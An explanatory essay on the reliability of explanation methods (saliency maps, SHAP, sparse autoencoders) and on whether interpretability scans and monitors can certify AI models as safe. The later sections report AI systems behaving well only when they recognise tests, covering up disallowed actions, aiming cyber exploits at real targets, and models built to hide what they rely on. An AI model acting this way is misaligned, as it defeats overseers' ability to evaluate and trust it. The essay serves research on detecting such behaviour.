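Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, found two problems with using the randomization test to rank methods. One is that maps made of unrelated random values provably get close to the best possible score on a common measure of visual similarity. Plain gradients in deep networks are also noisy, so they get an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

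The other problem is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of a network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, no layer above them can respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomization. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues proved that if every signal in one group is at least ten times as large as every signal in another group of the same size, the chance that random weights let the weaker group contribute more is at most about 3%. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around a layer unchanged, so randomizing that layer's weights doesn't affect those connections.

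Binder and colleagues compared the test with another check, in which they blurred the parts of a picture that a map scored highest and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation did clearly better on this check than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. A weakness of the check is that blurring produces pictures unlike those in the training data. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should respond to a model's weights, but think the test should give only a pass or a fail. They note earlier work in which Integrated Gradients passed once researchers kept the signs of its scores, which fits Adebayo and colleagues' figures.

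Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the picture, so that most of the noise cancels out before the comparison. The other randomizes the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

(disorder after − disorder before) / disorder before

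A map whose disorder rises from 2.0 to 2.5 scores 0.25. This version does not compare two pictures, so noise no longer counts as a sign of quality.

The repaired test changed the rankings. Guided Backpropagation moved above the plain gradient, and in some settings GradCAM, which had passed in 2018, ranked slightly below a map of random values. All ten methods produced at least somewhat different explanations when the network became random, so all would pass a pass-or-fail test, but none came close to the change that Hedström and colleagues would expect from a perfectly faithful method. Even with the repairs, no version of the test scored above 0.74 on a reliability scale where 1 is ideal.

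The requirement behind the 2018 ranking of methods has held up, although the ranking itself has not held up well. Adebayo and colleagues had offered the tests only as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks. Researchers have since used similar comparisons with random networks to test sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's internal activity as a combination of a few learned features.

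### What SHAP scores leave open

Mathematical results cover whole families of models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that give each input a score and meet two conditions. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output for a set of comparison cases. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both meet these conditions. SHAP, a popular method, divides the difference among the inputs by averaging what each one adds to different combinations of the others.

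In an invented example, two banks use models that predict repayment from income alone. Both models give an applicant earning €30,000 a 0.42 chance of repayment, and both average 0.60 over all applicants. Completeness therefore requires the same income score at both banks, 0.42 − 0.60 = −0.18. Another €1,000 of income would raise the applicant's predicted chance to 0.44 at one bank but lower it to 0.40 at the other, where it rises again only at much higher incomes. The applicant can't tell from the score whether earning slightly more would help or hurt.

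Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with many inputs. For any behaviour near the applicant and any score, there is a model that has both, because the model can bend far from the applicant to produce the required average. This limits every rule for reading the scores:

rate of correct alarms ≤ rate of false alarms

Both rates are for the worst case. If a rule has at least a 90% chance of detecting any model that depends on income, then for some model that ignores income near the applicant, it also has at least a 90% chance of raising a false alarm. In the worst case, the rule does no better than raising an alarm at random 90% of the time.

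The proof assumes that some comparison cases lie outside the range of incomes in question, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the models are flexible enough to vary freely outside that range, as neural networks of reasonable size are. SHAP gives the right answer for linear models because they lack this flexibility.

A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each explanation method to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to random guessing on images. The experiments show that the problem also occurs in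 trained networks, but these networks were small, so the results don't show how common it is in large models.

People use SHAP to predict what a change would do, although a defender could call that a mistake and say that SHAP correctly divides up a prediction's difference from the average. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took scores close to zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival.

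For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. They consider models whose output never changes faster than their input, and ask whether a 5% change in an input can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random tries would detect such an effect about 92% of the time for one input. When ten inputs change together, detecting it more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 tries. A bank could easily run its model that many times, but an applicant who has only a refusal letter couldn't.

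### When an explanation does narrow things down

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked what a person learns from one explanation. They start with all the models the person considers possible and keep those that give the right output for the case. From these, they keep only the models for which the explanation would also be correct. They call the explanation informative if this second step leaves a group of models that is less able to fit random labels. Ruling out a few odd models is therefore not enough if the group remains just as flexible.

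| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | The gradient has a known maximum size and can't change quickly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual | Any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the explanation guarantees that no smaller change reverses the decision |

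The guarantee in the last row can make a large difference to a loan applicant. A bank that says "€4,000 more income would have secured the loan" reveals its decision for one other case. If it also guarantees that no smaller change to the applicant's details would have secured the loan, it reveals its decision for every case within that distance. Günther and colleagues note that the programs people use to find counterfactuals don't give this guarantee. Gradients can also become informative if the developer guarantees a limit on how much they vary near the case, provided their size also has a known limit.

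"Not informative" is a narrow finding. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a small enough change in an input. This is consistent with the "not informative" finding because "small enough" may mean a region that contains no other real case. Günther and colleagues' definition of "informative" is also easy to meet, since it doesn't measure how much a person learns.

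Their result partly supports Rudin, because people need to know that a model is simple in some respect before they can learn much from explanations of single cases. But the model doesn't have to be one that people can read. Günther and colleagues point to accurate image classifiers whose outputs vary smoothly, which would meet the condition for gradients. Someone would still have to show that a particular bank's or hospital's model has this property.

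### Do people notice a faulty model?

An explanation can contain useful information that people fail to use. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that identifies dog breeds. The participants saw photographs, the model's predictions and saliency maps, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some models were sound and others had deliberate faults.

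One faulty model relied on a spurious signal, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. In a separate check without participants, the researchers had trained a network on pictures of birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. When the network was then given the backgrounds alone, it labelled 97% of them as the animal they had appeared with in training, and the saliency maps did highlight the backgrounds.

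Participants made only limited use of such clues. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps (SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture), the median rating was 4 for the sound model and 2 for the spurious one. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants said the spurious model's maps didn't highlight what they had expected, but some still recommended the model.

Participants were firmer about a model trained on wrongly labelled pictures, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1 for the three kinds of map. But they mostly gave the model's predictions as their reason. The maps would have helped little, because in the researchers' own check a mislabelled picture got a similar map whether the network had trained on its wrong label or its right one. All participants saw maps, so the study can't show whether people would have done worse without them.

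These results are less encouraging than those of the wolf experiment, where the flaw was easy to recognise. Adebayo also led a later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), which concludes that explanations have often helped people confirm a spurious signal they already suspected, but that people seem to struggle to use them to find one nobody expected. The pneumonia researchers faced this harder problem, since they feared patterns that nobody had thought to look for.

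## Whether interpretability can certify that an AI model is safe

The pneumonia researchers rejected their networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Developers of large language models have the same problem with more at stake, since a model might deceive people or pursue aims its developers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that developers should examine the inner workings of their models. He hopes for a "brain scan" with "a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues", such as tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, use training to correct the problems they found, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI before and after treatment.

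Amodei set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years. He thinks talking to a model can't settle whether it is deceptive, just as asking people whether they are terrorists wouldn't settle much. The scan would be an independent check, so he advises developers to be very hesitant about training a model on the scan's results and not to consult the scan too often during training. Either could teach the model to pass the scan whether or not it is safe.

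A scan with a high probability of finding most problems would not certify that a model is safe. But Amodei expects such scans to become a key part of how developers test and deploy the most capable models, so someone would have to decide what developers may do with a model when a scan finds no problems.

### What a certificate would need

An explanation that certified a model as safe would have to meet four requirements, and the three critiques cast doubt on all of them.

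| Requirement | How it can fail | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is faithful | It looks the same for a network that has learned nothing | Adebayo and colleagues' randomization tests |
| It covers all the behaviour that matters | It is simpler than the model, so it leaves something out | Rudin's argument about surrogates |
| People read it correctly | It is plausible and reassuring but misleading | Lipton's warning about explanations made to please |
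| It still holds in deployment | Conditions change, as when a hospital stops sending asthmatic patients to intensive care | Lipton's question about trust when conditions change |

None of the three papers tested a tool for interpreting a large language model, so applying their critiques to such tools is an inference. Covering all the behaviour that matters is probably harder for language models. A bail model takes a fixed list of facts and returns a score, whereas a language model can receive any text and act over many steps, so nobody can list all the relevant behaviour.

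Even a faithful and complete description of a model wouldn't establish that it is safe. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a faithful explanation of an accurate model describes the model and can't, on its own, show how the world works. Their argument concerns scientific discovery, but it also applies to the pneumonia networks. Even a perfect description of those networks would have revealed the danger only to someone who knew why asthmatic patients survived.

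### Does looking inside escape the critiques?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Moshkovitz and colleagues class it as post-hoc, along with sparse autoencoders and the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. The label fits written reasoning less well than the other two, because the model can use that text to reach its answer.

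Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on a model's internals that aims mainly at scientific understanding. A safety certificate would not be exempt, because people would rely on it to make decisions. But calling a method post-hoc doesn't show that its explanations are unfaithful.

The best reply to the critiques is that researchers can change a network's internals and see whether its behaviour changes as their explanation predicts. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When the researchers added a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, it got only 48.1% right, about the same as guessing. They traced the errors to a single feature, a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing requests, which kept the model from attending to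 the correct answer. Suppressing the feature raised accuracy to 93%.

A saliency map could at most have highlighted the added statement. Researchers can test a map by altering the pixels it highlights, as Binder and colleagues did, but this does not examine the steps between input and output. Goel and colleagues made a claim about one of those steps that the experiment could have disproved. They present the work as preliminary and chose a behaviour that is unusually easy to trigger and measure.

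Interventions can also mislead researchers. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) lists "self-repair" among the obstacles to fully understanding a network. When researchers disable one part, other parts can take over its work, so an important part may seem unimportant. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) includes validating descriptions among the field's unsolved problems.

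### Sparse autoencoders

To intervene on a concept, researchers first have to find it. A language model's hidden state seems to represent far more concepts than it has numbers, so most of the numbers take part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. Its encoder decides which features from a large dictionary are active and how strongly, and its decoder adds up their directions to rebuild the hidden state:

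hidden state ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the state accurately from only a few features. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one model this way, though he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts.

Accurately reconstructing a hidden state from a set of features doesn't prove that the network itself uses those features. For example, a hypothetical hidden state (3, 2) equals both 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) and 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, 0). Both descriptions are exact and use two features, so this hidden state gives no reason to prefer either. Comparing many hidden states can narrow the choice.

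In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders can recover known features. They built artificial hidden states from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four autoencoder designs the number of features to find. When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they accounted for about 67% of the variation in the hidden states.

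In a more realistic setting, some features were thousands of times rarer than others. All four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7 to 9%. A researcher who saw only how much variation each design accounted for couldn't have told which one recovered the most features. The autoencoders mostly missed rare features, which is worrying for safety because a tendency to deceive might also appear rarely. However, the artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in a real network. TopK's success in the simpler setting also shows that an autoencoder can sometimes find the true features.

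### Comparing them with random baselines

Because nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random. Their main tests used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and dictionaries of 73,728 features. A "frozen decoder" had random directions that training couldn't change. A "frozen encoder" had fixed random values for the weights that determine which passages activate a feature. A "soft-frozen decoder" could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

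They used four common tests:

- **Rebuilding**: how much of the variation in the hidden states the autoencoder accounts for.
- **Interpretability**: one copy of a language model describes a feature from passages that activate it, and another uses the description to guess which of 100 passages activate it. Guessing at random would score 0.50.
- **Probing**: the researchers pick the feature that best matches a concept, such as positive sentiment, and use it alone to sort examples. Guessing would again score 0.50.
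- **Causal editing**: they swap some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the language model places Paris in Japan but still writes that people there speak French.

| Test | Fully trained | Baseline in the main comparison | Strictly frozen versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 to 0.60 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | About 30% of features above 0.7 (frozen encoder) |
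| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.63 |

The scores come from slightly different settings, so small gaps mean little. The close matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that starting point. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, a similarity of 0.6 is far higher than chance would produce, so the soft-frozen decoder could still learn. The strictly frozen versions did clearly worse at rebuilding and causal editing, so full training has some benefit.

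A strictly frozen decoder matched full training on probing at one setting. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. The results also weaken the causal reply to the critics. A successful edit shows that changing the hidden state changed the output, but not that the network itself uses the edited features. Random directions can often produce such an edit too, especially when training selects which of them to swap.

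Unlike the 2018 randomization tests, this experiment left the network intact and randomized part of the autoencoder. It shows that good scores on the tests used to evaluate autoencoders are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. A particular autoencoder may still have found them, and the experiment doesn't show that autoencoders ignore what a network has learned. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the tests, not judging the method. A new design that clearly beat their baselines would have better evidence in its favour.

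Autoencoders have had mixed results on practical tasks. Google DeepMind's researchers expected classifiers built on a few autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. The researchers still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

### Finding a fault and finding none

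When a scan suggests a fault, researchers can check it by other means. Google DeepMind describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

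The subtraction removed only part of the recognition, so the true rate could be above 8%. It could also be lower if the subtraction disturbed the model in other ways, which Google DeepMind calls a core difficulty of such work. The earlier 0% was wrong, and researchers now had behaviour they could examine, whatever the true rate.

Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes the researcher Neel Nanda's view that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. Their scan detects 60% of deceptive models and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. If it finds deception, the chance rises to 87%. If it finds none, the chance falls only to 4.3%:

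(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.043

To bring the chance down to 0.1%, the scan would have to detect just over 99% of deceptive models.

Nobody knows how often an interpretability scan would detect a fault in a real AI model. Doctors learn how often MRI misses tumours because some patients with clean scans later fall ill, while AI developers have to rely largely on tests using models with planted faults. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But those teams knew that something was wrong. Researchers have also built models whose explanations hide what the models rely on.

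Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents were discovered, so they can't show how many others went unnoticed.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda asked how much of a model people must understand before they can rule out deception: 90%, 99% or 99.99%. One reader suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations accounted for no more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model they covered. The suggestion also depends on what "understand" means, because a feature with a harmless label may carry other information, as concepts can in Steerling-8B.

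Another reader argued that people need only evidence of whether deception is high and rising or low and falling from one model to the next. This aim is more realistic, but the trend could mislead if newer models were also better at avoiding detection.

### What the laboratories now expect

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to more practical goals. The researchers were disappointed with progress and thought near-complete understanding was still far off. They now prefer problems on which they can measure success, and try simple methods first, such as reading a model's written reasoning. They also saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become efficient enough to replace the leading ones, although Guide Labs has since reported a small penalty in experiments on much smaller models. They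 don't want ambitious research to stop, but see it as one of several approaches that might work.

Nanda (2025), writing in a personal capacity in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, expects no current line of research to produce highly reliable safeguards for AI far more capable than people. He would use interpretability as one of several layers of defence. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he praised probes, simple classifiers that look in a model's internal activity for signs of deception, for example. But a probe can learn to detect something that accompanies deception in its training examples rather than deception itself, as the wolf classifier learned to detect snow.

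Several layers of monitoring help less if they miss the same cases. Suppose one monitor reads a model's written reasoning and misses 20% of harmful actions, while another reads its internal activity and misses 40%. If the misses are unrelated, only 8% of harmful actions get past both. If the second monitor misses every action that the first one misses, 20% do.

Anthropic's team has made a similar shift. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work, and now puts more effort into safety research that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. The shift is compatible with Amodei's 2027 goal, since a tool could detect most problems without explaining everything a model does.

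Some newer tools describe a language model's internal activity in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write these descriptions and another to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that it sometimes took a situation to be a test without saying so. The researchers supported this finding with independent methods, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward faithful descriptions.

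Lindsey reports that tools of this kind are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor has the advantage over a pre-release scan of checking the model under the conditions in which people use it. But it can raise an alarm only once the model has started to do something wrong, so it can't support a promise of safety made before release.
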